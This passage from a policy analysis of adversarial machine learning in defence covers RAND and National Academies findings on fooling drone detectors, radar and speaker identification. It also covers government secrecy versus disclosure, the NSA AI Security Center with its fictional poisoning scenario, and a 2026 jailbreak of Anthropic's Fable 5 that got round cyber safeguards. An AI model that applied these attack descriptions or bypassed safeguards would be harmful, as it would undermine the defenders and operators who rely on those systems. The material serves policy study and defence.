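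In their simulations, the success rate against a model that outlines vehicles seen from above fell from 69 per cent at 19–30 metres to 4 per cent at 50–63 metres. With models that draw a box around each vehicle, between half and nine-tenths of the apparent success came from having an object of that size on the roof, whatever its pattern. A success rate published without such a comparison may therefore exaggerate how much the attacker's special knowledge contributed.

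On 24 test images, a printable pattern that Shrestha and colleagues designed to work on all vehicles and views succeeded 42 per cent of the time, while patterns they fitted to each image succeeded every time. They had full knowledge of the model in both cases, so the difference came from knowing exactly what the camera would see. They treat the fitted patterns as an upper bound, since no real attacker would know the picture in advance. But an air force that flies its drones at predictable heights along predictable routes gives attackers some of that knowledge.

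### Radar and radio

RAND's other tests suggest that an enemy who wants to hide often does better with old methods. In a simulation of radar imagery, Zhang and colleagues placed small metal reflectors on vehicles, which lowered a detector's combined score for finding and identifying vehicles from 57 to 32 out of 100. Reflectors scattered at random had no effect. Retraining the detector on images with reflectors brought its score back up to 56. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which can draw a closer look.

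An attacker could instead transmit false signals to the radar. These might deceive human analysts as well as software, but they exploit the radar, so the attacker needs to know more about the radar and its movements than about the model.

For intercepted speech, Zhang and colleagues tested a speaker-identification system on Mandarin recordings. It was right 82 per cent of the time on clean recordings. An adversarial attack tailored by computer reduced this to 70 per cent, ordinary static to 56 per cent, and a lower sampling rate to 32 per cent. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the tailored attack, because its inventors designed it against transcription software rather than speaker identification. The tailored attack also left much less obvious traces in the signal than the crude methods.

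RAND was least reassuring about speech. By the time of its study, other researchers had a speaker-recognition attack that needed no access to the model's internals. It succeeded in 34 to 68 per cent of transfer tests and 70 to 100 per cent of over-the-air tests. Most over-the-air tests took place in quiet rooms with the microphone beside the loudspeaker, but Zhang and colleagues thought such attacks could be approaching military usefulness.

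### Will attackers get access?

A year after the RAND study, an expert committee advising the US Air Force was similarly calm about the threat, but for a different reason. Finding 5-1 of its National Academies report, *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), states that existing research considers attacks requiring unimpeded access to a model, and that these are "unlikely to be practical" given the ordinary protections of deployed Air Force systems. RAND had given the attacker full access in its drone trials and found that the obstacle was delivering the attack, whereas the committee thought the attacker would not get that access.

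The committee also raises the main objection to its own Finding 5-1, that attacks can transfer from a more accessible model. The finding depends on the assumption that such transfer fails. RAND's classifier test is evidence against that assumption, while the car tests support it. The finding is therefore plausible for complex military systems but unsafe to rely on for a system built on a popular public model and public data.

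An attacker may also gain access through an ordinary break-in. The National Academies committee considers this the most likely route to an AI component. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) similarly judges that, for an attacker who already has a way in, cyber attacks on the AI part of a system are often more practical than mathematical ones. RAND set this route aside because it would require a cyberattack, and pointed out that an intruder inside the network could do more destructive things. But destruction gets noticed, so an intruder who wants to stay might prefer to quietly alter the model's inputs.

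In Finding 5-2, the committee reports that researchers measure attacks and defences on standard datasets that are inadequate for simulating operational attacks, that making a model more robust often seems to lower its ordinary performance, and that defences stop known attacks but not new ones. If the last point is right, defenders have to keep learning about new attacks, and a defence's good performance last year is weak evidence that it will work this year. The committee also warns that if a model is trained heavily on examples of attacks, an opponent with limited access to it might be able to work out which attacks its owners had prepared for.

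Both reports are now dated, and their reasons for not being alarmed apply poorly to other kinds of attack. Poisoning training data, for example, does not require fooling a camera at 60 metres. Lohn notes that changing a single item of data can sometimes be enough, although attackers often have to train their own model to confirm that the poison works. The National Academies committee considers it intractable to test a model against every possible backdoor trigger. For poisoning, the useful information to keep secret is the source of the training data.

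RAND's field results don't apply to prompt injection, because a printed pattern degrades with distance and light, whereas a sentence in a document reaches a language model intact. The attacker mainly needs to know which documents the model reads and which tools it can use. An agency that hides its model's parameters but lets the model read public web pages is therefore still exposed to prompt injection.

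### Keeping a spare model

A model's owner might keep others in reserve in case secrecy fails. Zhang and colleagues tested a defence of this kind, which they call shelved models. The owner splits the training data into several parts, trains a separate model on each, and deploys one. When there is credible evidence that an enemy has stolen the deployed model's parameters, the owner discards that model and deploys the next, which turns the thief's white-box attack into a black-box one.

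The defence makes each model much less accurate under attack because each learns from less data. Under the same black-box attack, a classifier trained on all the data kept 18 per cent accuracy, while classifiers trained on a third of it kept 10 to 12 per cent. If an attacker had stolen the full classifier, its accuracy would have fallen to 8 per cent. The defence therefore improves accuracy by 2 to 4 points after a theft, but lowers it by 6 to 8 points against attackers who have stolen nothing. Zhang and colleagues suggest that it may be worthwhile only where theft is very likely.

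The National Academies committee suggests that the Air Force consider "battle reserve" models. It doesn't describe them, but the phrase implies a model kept out of use until war so the enemy can't study it beforehand. Training the reserve on all the available data would avoid the loss of accuracy, but would leave the reserve vulnerable if that data had leaked. In RAND's test, attackers with the data and the architecture did almost as well as those with the model itself. A useful reserve would probably need its own data, and it would have to be tested thoroughly in secret.

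### The time it takes to respond

Zhang and colleagues expect both sides to suffer failures in war, as they did with radar and radio countermeasures in the Second World War, and the side that recovers faster to gain the advantage. They describe recovery as a loop:

- **Noticing the attack** takes a highly variable time. It depends on luck, on how often people make spot checks, or on statistical alerts.
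- **Deciding on a response**, whether a software patch, another countermeasure or new TTPs for the crews, takes days to weeks.
- **Putting it into effect** takes hours for a software update and weeks for training people.

Noticing an attack is the first step in responding to it, and the only step that can take indefinitely long, because an attack that hides a vehicle produces no alarm and the operators see an empty field. Suppose a squadron's spot checks would catch a new pattern after three months and the fix takes two weeks. Halving the repair time would save one week, while a warning from an ally who found the pattern yesterday would save nearly three months.

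A second sensor, such as radar, can also shorten the first step, because a printed pattern does not fool it. Zhang and colleagues doubt that a simple majority vote is enough to combine sensors, and cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software reclassified her at least six times in the 5.6 seconds before impact and discarded her earlier track each time, so it never predicted that she would cross the car's path. They recommend software that keeps tracking an object when its label changes. They also suggest running detectors at several image scales, since a pattern that works at one scale is unlikely to work at all of them.

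The RAND study, which Lohn co-wrote, describes updating a model against a specific attack as often trivial, while his own primer describes the underlying weaknesses as hard to repair. The two claims are compatible, because retraining against one pattern leaves the enemy free to design another. Each warning still makes more work for the enemy. In RAND's example, nobody will keep repainting a football field if the other side spots the new pattern within days.

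A warning helps most if the recipient can use it to retrain its model, which takes sample images as well as a description. Retraining people is slower, and RAND recommends that the Department invest in support teams that can quickly detect and respond to attacks. Crews who already know what such attacks look like would also have less to learn when one occurs.

### What to hide and what to spread

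If these results hold, the items most worth hiding are those that let an attacker test an attack beforehand. They include copies of the model, its training data, samples of what its sensor records, the heights and routes a drone flies, and the way the system combines detections over time. They also include the results of trials against a named system, because Wang and colleagues could not have predicted from published work which two of their 30 combinations would succeed. Hiding the architecture matters less, since a competent opponent can guess much of it.

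General descriptions of techniques are worth sharing, since the car tests suggest that they give an opponent little that works on an unfamiliar system. However, the committee wanted work on attacking enemy AI to be classified at an appropriate level. Warnings of a current attack should go out fastest, even when the details are incomplete.

Defences should be sorted by whether they depend on secrecy. Checking a camera against radar still helps when the attacker knows about it, because the attacker then has to deceive both. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found that scrambling images in a way the attacker could not copy made attacks much less effective, but it also cut the classifier's accuracy by 20 per cent. An agency can recommend that method to others, but each user has to keep its own scrambling pattern secret.

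Failed attacks are also worth reporting, at least among people who trust one another. Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some of the academic attacks they tried, and suspected that the published examples were cherry-picked. An agency that does not hear about such failures may spend money defending against attacks that do not work.

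## When do governments keep attack methods secret?

An agency that learns how to fool its own drone's detector may also have learned how to fool an enemy's. If it warns everyone who builds detectors so they can prepare, the enemy may hear and prepare too. Keeping the method secret preserves a possible weapon but leaves the agency's own side exposed. CSET, the Georgetown centre that published Lohn's primer, summarises a forecast in *National Defense Magazine* of a lasting contest in which the US military and its adversaries protect their own AI while developing ways to attack each other's.

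The National Academies committee that advised the US Air Force leaned towards secrecy. It recommended research on detecting and mitigating attacks, and on counter-AI, which means using AML against an opponent's systems. It wrote that this work should stay at "appropriate levels of classification" because "the adversary may be vulnerable to similar attacks", but it did not suggest a level. Read literally, the advice covers defensive research as well as offensive. The committee also wanted test teams to have "the most up-to-date attack knowledge", which is harder to arrange when fewer people are allowed to see the research.

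### How classification works

In the United States, Executive Order 13526 of 2009 sets the basic rules. Only officials with "original classification authority", which the President grants or lets others delegate in writing, can decide to classify information. They must judge that its release would damage national security. Information is Confidential if its release would cause damage, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. These officials record their decisions in classification guides, which everyone else who writes about the subject applies.

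Writers mark each paragraph separately, because one report can contain facts of very different sensitivity. Suppose an agent abroad obtains an enemy drone, and engineers find a printed pattern that defeats its detector. Their report might contain three kinds of information:

- **The method.** Woo and Lee have already published the fact that printed patterns can weaken aerial detectors, so this paragraph could be unclassified. The government can classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, which rules out their paper.
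- **The target.** The size and position of the pattern that works against this drone might be Secret, since the enemy could use them to find the fault.
- **The source.** The way the drone was obtained might be Top Secret, since the agent's life could depend on it.

Further markings state which foreign partners, if any, may read each part.

Many people who need the warning, such as engineers at a company that makes detectors, have no security clearance. The agency can write them a "tear-line" version, which gives the substance of a report without its sensitive sources and methods. The name comes from paper reports, on which a line separated the text for wider release from the rest. The writer removes the source, then any detail that only that source could have supplied, then anything that identifies the target. Someone must also check that readers cannot work out the missing facts from what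 remains.

In the drone example, the tear-line might be: "Printed patterns on vehicle roofs can defeat aerial detectors. Check doubtful areas with radar." This is safe to release, but an engineer would also want to know the detector type, the drone's height and how often the pattern worked. Anyone who has read Woo and Lee would learn little except that a government now takes the threat seriously. A tear-line is more useful when the protective step is simple and does not depend on the missing details.

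The US government has a procedure for deciding whether to reveal software flaws, and what it publishes about that procedure can be very brief. The *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* is a single page that accompanies a classified report to Congress. It was released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, and contains only three figures and an acknowledgement that a fourth is unknown.

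### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) applies to flaws that a US agency has discovered and the public doesn't know about. The government can tell the vendor, who can then fix the flaw for everyone, or keep the flaw secret for use in spying and other operations. FCW's *White House goes public with bug disclosure policy* (2017) describes the charter the Trump administration released that November, which named the agencies involved and the considerations they weigh.

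The agency that finds a flaw submits it to a secretariat at the National Security Agency (NSA), which notifies the other agencies. Those with an interest say whether they want to disclose the flaw or keep it secret. If they disagree, a board of representatives from across the government discusses the case and can settle it by a vote. The board also reviews the flaws it has kept secret, normally once a year. A White House statement on the charter divides the interests at stake into defensive, operational (including intelligence and law enforcement), commercial, and international. Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, published an outline of a similar process in 2018.

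According to ODNI, the process led to the disclosure of 39 flaws in fiscal year 2023. Ten of these were reconsidered cases from earlier years, so agencies sometimes disclose flaws they had previously kept secret. The journalist Kim Zetter reports in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* that the number of flaws submitted for review and the number excluded from it appear only in the classified report. Without those numbers, outsiders cannot tell whether 39 is most of what the government found or a small part of it. ODNI also does not know how many of the 39 flaws vendors have patched, because the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

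### Does the process fit a weakness in a model?

The main benefit of disclosing a flaw under the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) is that the flaw can be fixed. This depends on whether there is someone to tell and whether they can do anything about it, and both vary among findings about AI.

| Finding | Whom the government could tell | What they could do | Fit with the VEP |
|---|---|---|---|
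| A coding error in software that runs models | The software's maintainers | Issue a patch | Good |
| A backdoor in a model that anyone can download | The publisher and the sites that host it | Withdraw the file and warn users | Fairly good |
| A prompt injection against a named product | The product's maker | Restrict what the model can reach, though attackers can reword the text | Partial |
| A printed pattern that fools many detectors | No single owner | Retrain each model or add another sensor | Poor |

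In the last case, warning everyone affected would come close to publishing the method. The board would also struggle to judge what it was giving up, because how well the pattern works depends on the detector and the conditions. The basic technique may already be public, leaving only the fact that it works on a particular target secret.

Companies have a similar problem with "universal" jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request. *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the vulnerability-disclosure project disclose.io, points out that such a jailbreak can affect every customer who connects to the model. Programmes that receive reports of flaws still have to decide whether to accept these findings, who should assess them, and how long to wait before publication.

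The charter defines a vulnerability broadly, as a weakness in an information system, which can include a trained model. But it excludes misuse of a product's available features. A language model is built to follow written instructions, so an agency could argue that a prompt injection only misuses that feature and needs no review.

Recent public orders do not settle when the government may keep attack methods secret. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a clearinghouse to find software vulnerabilities and coordinate their repair. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, reports that the White House launched it on 14 July under the name Gold Eagle. *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, by the law firm Wiley, describes the clearinghouse as dealing with software flaws that AI has discovered.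 It therefore covers an error that an AI model finds in a web browser, but apparently not a pattern that fools an AI model. The order also gives the NSA the lead in deciding, through classified tests, which models have advanced hacking abilities, with results shared with developers "as appropriate". It does not mention the VEP or specify whether the government may keep secret a flaw that the clearinghouse finds.

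Three days later the President signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in defence and intelligence. He gave officials until 3 October to submit standard methods for testing AI "at appropriate classification levels", with publication only "where appropriate". By the same date, defence, energy and intelligence leaders were to form partnerships with willing companies to secure advanced AI, and the NSA was to work through its AI Security Center. The partnerships may include shared threat intelligence and joint red-team exercises. The memorandum's definition of AI incident response covers adversarial attacks, but its published text does not mention the VEP.

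The President also ordered a classified annex within 90 days, by 3 September. The annex could contain a rule on disclosing AI weaknesses, but a company without access could not know whether the rule applied to a flaw in its own model. The closest thing to a public rule is in the administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which, according to Cybersecurity Dive, recommends that federal agencies prioritise sharing information about AI vulnerabilities with the private sector. That recommendation favours disclosure in general but provides no procedure for cases where an intelligence agency objects.

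### The foil that Britain held back

The Royal Air Force (RAF) faced the same conflict in the Second World War over "Window", the codename for strips of aluminium foil that bombers dropped to produce false echoes on enemy radar. British scientists had shown by 1942 that it could work, but the RAF did not use it until July 1943, over Hamburg. The RAF Museum's *Bundle of Window* attributes the delay to fear that the German air force would copy the foil and use it against British radar. Churchill's scientific adviser, Professor Lindemann, warned that this could lead to a new Blitz, according to Wikipedia's *Chaff (countermeasure)*.

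Churchill's account, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, describes an argument within the Royal Air Force. Bomber Command wanted to use the foil at once to save its aircraft. Fighter Command, which defended Britain, wanted to keep it secret at least until someone found a countermeasure. Churchill called the heads of both commands to a conference on 22 June 1943. They guessed that the Germans had already thought of the device. The German bomber force had also declined, so Britain had less to fear than in 1940 if Germany copied the foil.

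A history column from IEEE AESS, a professional society for aerospace engineers, dates Churchill's authorisation to 23 July. This fits Churchill's own account if the June conference left the starting date open. A 1945 press report in the *Heinl radio business letter* dates the first use to 24 July. Bomber Command lost 12 of the 791 aircraft it sent that night, a much smaller share than usual.

*Düppel considerations*, a specialist account of German radar, says that the Germans knew of the effect and tested it from 1941. They called the foil Düppel. According to IEEE AESS, Hermann Göring, the head of the Luftwaffe, kept the results strictly secret and banned its use, for much the same reason as the British. For a time, each air force was protecting a secret that the other already knew. By 1943 Britain was doing far more of the bombing, so not using the foil mainly protected Germany.

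The case shows how badly a government can misjudge what its secrecy achieves. The British could not ask whether Germany had thought of foil without giving the idea away, and an agency with a new AML method has the same problem. The case also suggests that a method too dangerous to reveal while one's own side depends on a weak detector may be worth using once that detector has been replaced.

The comparison fails in two ways. Foil of the right length affects any radar that uses a matching wavelength, so each air force could be confident that it would work on the other's equipment. AML is less predictable, as Wang and colleagues found with commercial cars. Using foil also revealed the method on the first night, because the strips fell to the ground, whereas an enemy may never notice that a model has missed a vehicle or that somebody has poisoned its training data. An AML method could therefore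 stay secret even after repeated use.

The more important difference is that the radar at stake in 1943 belonged mostly to armed forces, whereas a method that fools a military image classifier may also work on a car or a security camera. A government that keeps such a method secret leaves the owners of those cars and cameras exposed without consulting them. The VEP is the better comparison in this respect because its decisions take commercial interests into account.

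### Weighing secrecy against disclosure

The best argument for secrecy is that disclosure can't be reversed, whereas an agency that keeps a method secret can still publish it later. This argument is stronger in AML because defences often fail against new attacks, so an unfamiliar method may be the only kind that works against a well-prepared enemy. And if nobody can fully repair the weakness, publication helps attackers immediately but only partly helps defenders. Governments do lose capabilities when they disclose. FCW quotes a remark about the VEP's results: "We have given up some really exquisite capabilities".

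Keeping a method secret also works only if rivals do not find it themselves. If a rival has a 20 per cent chance of discovering it in any given year, the chance that the rival has not found it after three years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 per cent. The real annual chance for AML is unknown, but it could easily be higher than it was for wartime radar, which only a few governments researched. The National Academies committee attributes the rapid evolution of attacks to attention from universities, companies and governments. The agency may not learn that a rival has found its method until somebody uses it against the agency.

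Secrets can also leak. When the government released the VEP charter, The Washington Times (2017) noted concern over classified hacking tools that the government had lost and others had used in large attacks. Microsoft had already patched the flaw used in WannaCry, the best-known of these attacks, so people who had installed the patch were protected, but the victims of a leaked AML method might have no patch to install.

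The growing use of AI in government strengthens the case for telling defenders about attack methods. In NSPM-11, the President tells defence and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to adapt commercial and open-source technology. If an agency and its enemy build on the same open model, a secret weakness in that model gives each a way to attack the other, and the side that relies on the model more has more to lose. Most people who could strengthen the model work outside government and cannot read a classified report about the weakness.

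A former leader of digital transformation at the CIA argued in a 2025 column for The Cipher Brief that government, industry and universities need ways to share intelligence about new attack capabilities. The column uses "counter-AI" mainly to mean defence, and the "offensive capabilities" it recommends are red teams that test an organisation's own systems. It doesn't address the harder case, in which an agency wants to keep a method secret so that it can use it against someone else.

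Fighter Command's condition, secrecy only until there was an antidote, is a reasonable starting point for that case. But many AML methods may never have a complete antidote, and an agency that waited for one could keep the secret indefinitely. A fixed review date would avoid this, and the VEP's yearly review is a model. At each review, the agency could check whether the method still works on the enemy's current system, whether similar work has appeared in public, and how many of its own side's systems remain exposed. In the meantime, it could recommend a second sensor or tighter limits on what a model can access, without saying which attack prompted the advice.

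## How do defence agencies share with AI companies and research laboratories?

To warn a company about an attack, an agency needs someone there whom it is allowed to tell. In the United States, the main defence body for such contacts is the AI Security Center (AISC), which the NSA set up in late 2023. SecurityWeek reports that the NSA did so after one of its studies identified the theft and sabotage of AI models as a major national security challenge.

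Mammen, Kline and Wall describe the first year of the NSA's AI Security Center in *AI Collaboration & Partnership* (2025), an issue of the agency's research magazine, The Next Wave. The centre's job is to protect AI in the companies that supply the armed forces and in "national security systems", which include weapons, space platforms and any network that carries classified information. It is part of the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which the NSA created in 2020 to work with companies and other partners, so it started with an existing set of contacts. More than 1,000 cybersecurity companies had joined the larger centre by September 2024, when its head, Kristina Walter, told The Washington Times (2024) that she was forming a smaller number of partnerships with leading AI companies.

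The staff come from the NSA's cybersecurity and research directorates and include AI researchers, data scientists, network specialists, threat analysts and people who manage relations with outsiders. Mammen and her co-authors argue that companies and the NSA each hold information the other lacks. A company knows how its model was built and trained, and can see odd behaviour on its own servers. The NSA may know from foreign intelligence who wants to attack the model. RAND found that noticing an attack can be the slowest part of responding to one. An agency that reads the attacker's messages might notice the attack while the attacker is still preparing it.

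The centre divides its work into three parts:

- **Finding weaknesses.** It tests AI in national security systems whether or not an enemy has shown interest in them, and checks models for backdoors. It also studies how enemies could use AI to attack other systems.
- **Putting threat information to use.** It compares what its partners know, issues urgent warnings, and keeps track of longer-term weaknesses.
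- **Making AI safer to adopt.** It develops risk assessments, test data and formal standards, and oversees evaluations of commercial products.

### The threats exchange and its six categories

For the second of these tasks, the centre runs an AI threats information exchange, where companies, universities and government bodies discuss current and expected threats and what to do about them. It sorts threats into six categories so that everyone uses the same terms.

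| Category | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Model evasion or breakage | A running model does the wrong thing | Misclassified images, prompt injection, operators who trust the system blindly |
| Data poisoning | A model learns the wrong thing | Malicious training data, careless corrections from users |
| Inversion, leakage and privacy | A model reveals the wrong thing | Reconstructed training images, membership inference |
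| Model management and integrity | Someone tampers with a model at any point in its life | Backdoors, insiders, malware hidden in a model file |
| AI-enabled speed, scale and sophistication | Enemies use AI for cyber attacks | Software agents that break into networks, chatbots that coach novices |
| Generated media | Enemies use AI to produce convincing fakes | A cloned voice that persuades staff to transfer money |

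Only the first four categories concern attacks on AI, and even these are broader than AML because they include accidents. A language model that invents a fact falls under "evasion or breakage", as does one that an attacker has manipulated. Including accidents is useful for exchanging warnings, because an operator whose detector fails often cannot tell whether an enemy caused the failure. But it would make the number of reports in a category a poor measure of attacks.

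The categories also overlap. Prompt injection belongs to the first category if it makes a model misbehave and to the third if it extracts a secret. Backdoors come under model integrity, although attackers can plant them by poisoning the training data. Mammen and her co-authors accept that some categories may need splitting and that some threats fit none of them. They do not say how many participants there are or how the centre limits onward sharing.

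### A fictional attack, step by step

The article explains most fully how the centre would help a company in a short story set in 2027. A firewall at an American military base contains an AI intrusion detector, which regularly retrains on the network traffic it monitors. Foreign hackers obtain a copy and cannot get past it as delivered, so they try to poison it. They send harmless but slightly unusual traffic, which the detector learns to accept as normal, and keep shifting it until their planned attack would look normal too. They perfect this method on their copy before using it on the detector at the base.

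1. The NSA learns from fragments of intelligence that the hackers have a copy of some intrusion detector and want to know whether they can poison it. Only NSA staff know this. They cannot warn the maker because they do not know which product it is.
2. New intelligence identifies the product and includes samples of network data. The centre's analysts recognise the harmless starting traffic and several poisoned versions of it, so they now know the target and part of the method. They take this to the centre's director so that she can speak to the maker, which is already a partner. The company's leaders would learn at this point that their product is a target.
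3. An evaluation team tries to reproduce the attack. It consists of government staff, contractors, a few people from allied countries, and a company employee with a security clearance. The allies and the employee learn how the attack works, while the NSA learns how the detector works inside.
4. The team confirms that the attack is possible and finds a way to identify and remove poisoned data during retraining. The company's programmers turn this rough solution into working code. They need to know what the filter should remove, but not how the NSA found out about the attack.
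5. The company sends the update to its customers, including many military bases. Customers get the protection without having to learn the method. The hackers learn that something has gone wrong only when the firewall blocks them.

Mammen and her co-authors present this as fiction, and it is not evidence that the centre has ever stopped such an attack. The story also leaves out most of the usual difficulties. The intelligence includes samples of the poisoned traffic, the maker is already a partner, and one of its employees has a clearance. Without that employee, the NSA might have had to send a tear-line version that omitted the samples, leaving the maker with much less to work with.

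The flaw is also unusually easy to fix, because one company controls the retraining process and can update every copy. A printed pattern that fools many detectors could not be fixed this way. Even in the story, nobody warns other companies whose detectors retrain on live traffic, though their detectors could have the same weakness.

### Laboratories between government and industry

The centre adds to its staff through national laboratories, federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs) and university-affiliated research centers (UARCs). An FFRDC is an independent body that a government agency sponsors over many years to do research that the agency's own staff and ordinary contractors cannot do as well. A UARC is part of a university and maintains particular technical skills for the Department of Defense under a long-term arrangement.

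Federally funded research and development centres (FFRDCs) can examine a company's model without competing with the company. The Federation of American Scientists notes that their sponsoring agreements restrict outside work, so they do not depend on money from the developers whose models they might assess. Its examples include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, which helped to create the forerunner of ATLAS.

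The same issue of The Next Wave describes two joint projects. The NSA and the Georgia Tech Research Institute, a UARC, built a prototype that uses language models to process and add to reports about hackers, so that defenders can act on them sooner. The NSA also worked with Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Johns Hopkins University on a method for detecting text written by AI. Neither project involved exchanging methods for attacking or defending models. The text detector comes closest, since it addresses the last of the centre's six categories.

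### What the centre has done in public

Most of the centre's public output is guidance. OODA Loop's *NSA Artificial Intelligence Security Center* describes the centre's first publication, which advised defence companies and owners of national security systems on how to deploy AI built by others. In May 2025 the centre released advice on protecting the data that AI systems learn from and use (NSA, 2025). The NSA has since issued guidance on AI in industrial control systems and, according to Digital Watch's *NSA warns of AI supply chain risks in new cybersecurity guidance*, on the AI supply chain. Allied agencies co-signed some of these documents. The guidance is useful to companies new to the subject, but it contains general advice rather than warnings about particular attacks.

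A joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and CISA on 8 September 2026 was more specific. The agencies accused AI companies based in China of "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American ones. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and doing so without permission is a form of model extraction. They therefore told companies who was attacking them and how, which is much closer to sharing a TTP.

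By November 2026 the centre had a new name. President Trump had ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official communications, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. NSA's web page *Super Intelligence Security Center* still places the centre in the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center. The page describes the centre's subject as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which matches three of the original six categories. It does not give the number of partners, warnings or repaired systems. An intelligence agency has good reasons not to advertise the attacks it has stopped, so the missing figures are weak evidence that little has happened, but without them outsiders cannot judge how well the centre works.

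The NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in 2026 that the agency was also seeking access to every AI model on the market, according to ExecutiveGov. It wanted to evaluate the models and acquire the best ones faster. A company that reports a weakness to the NSA may therefore be reporting it to an agency that also advises the company, tests its models and might later buy them.

AI companies sometimes share information with the government. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports that in late 2026 AI developers disclosed findings that could weaken encryption, and that the NSA advised agencies on how to strengthen their systems. Those findings did not concern attacks on AI. A disclosure about an AI model in June 2026 had gone much less smoothly.

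### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It gave Mythos 5, which is very good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work, and released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards meant to block dangerous uses of that ability. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around the safeguards and got Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw.

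Amazon told Anthropic. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June, during a call about something else. They suggested that he tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. (A source quoted by Politico said instead that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model.)

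On the afternoon of 12 June, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw both models, according to a source at the company. A few hours later, the Commerce Department sent a letter that barred foreign nationals in any country, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using the models without a licence. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone that night.

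The two sides disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was and whether the company had refused to deal with it. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that senior officials called the order a last resort after hours of discussion. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source familiar with the government's thinking accuses the company of a "lack of seriousness". An official also said that other models did not pose the same threat because they were less capable than Mythos, so a weakness in Fable's safeguards mattered more.

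Officials were already uneasy about who could use Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable came out. Anthropic had told officials that it had added about 50 organisations to an approved list, including a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said it cut off a telecoms company soon after the government asked. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* reported a suspicion that a group linked to China had already used the jailbreak. The evidence for this is unclear, and Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access with it.

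Anthropic argued that the government had overreacted to a minor finding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company said that the letter contained no specific details and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. It said the technique amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It called this a "narrow, non-universal jailbreak", meaning one that unlocked one kind of behaviour rather than a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic doubted that any company could prevent every jailbreak, and argued that applying the same standard across the industry would halt new releases. A source close to the company denied to Axios that Anthropic had refused to resolve the issue.

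The company later tested other models on the same tasks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models the company tested could reproduce the code for exploiting one of them. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic had shown Amazon's report, considered the government's response far out of proportion. She said the researchers had asked the kind of questions that ordinary defenders ask. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) describes an open letter in which other security leaders made a similar case.

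The public evidence therefore supports Anthropic's view that this jailbreak gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But Anthropic produced much of that evidence, and the government has not published its own. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on the government's own evaluation of the risks and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic's comparisons also do not show whether someone could have extended the technique to reach abilities that only Mythos has.

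### How the two sides settled it

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. According to a US official cited in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), its first changes did not satisfy the NSA or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests advanced models. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller model that screens requests. It blocked Amazon's technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless programming requests more often. After government approval on 26 June, some American organisations regained access to Mythos. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable became publicly available again the next day.

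Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. This seems to conflict with the official's account, though CAISI could have thought the safeguards strong overall and still wanted this gap closed.

The government heard of the jailbreak within days of the model's release, but agreement on what to do about it took another 19 days. The NSA already had a centre for working with AI companies, and CAISI had arrangements to test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the most recent of these, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Yet the Treasury received the warning that set off the crisis from another company's chief executive, and Anthropic, which had seen Amazon's report, says the government gave it evidence only verbally.

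The two sides also had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak was. Anthropic has since begun to draft one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first measure. It might score high on ease of use, since it seems to have involved little more than a plain request. People who agreed on all four scores could therefore still disagree about whether to withdraw a model.

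Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, to report significant jailbreaks promptly, and to take part in the software-flaw clearinghouse now called Gold Eagle. The dispute could make other companies more or less open with the government. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his bureau can restrict their models if they do not cooperate voluntarily. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a policy research group, warned that the order could discourage companies from being open with the government. A company could react in both ways, submitting its models for testing but volunteering less about the weaknesses it finds.

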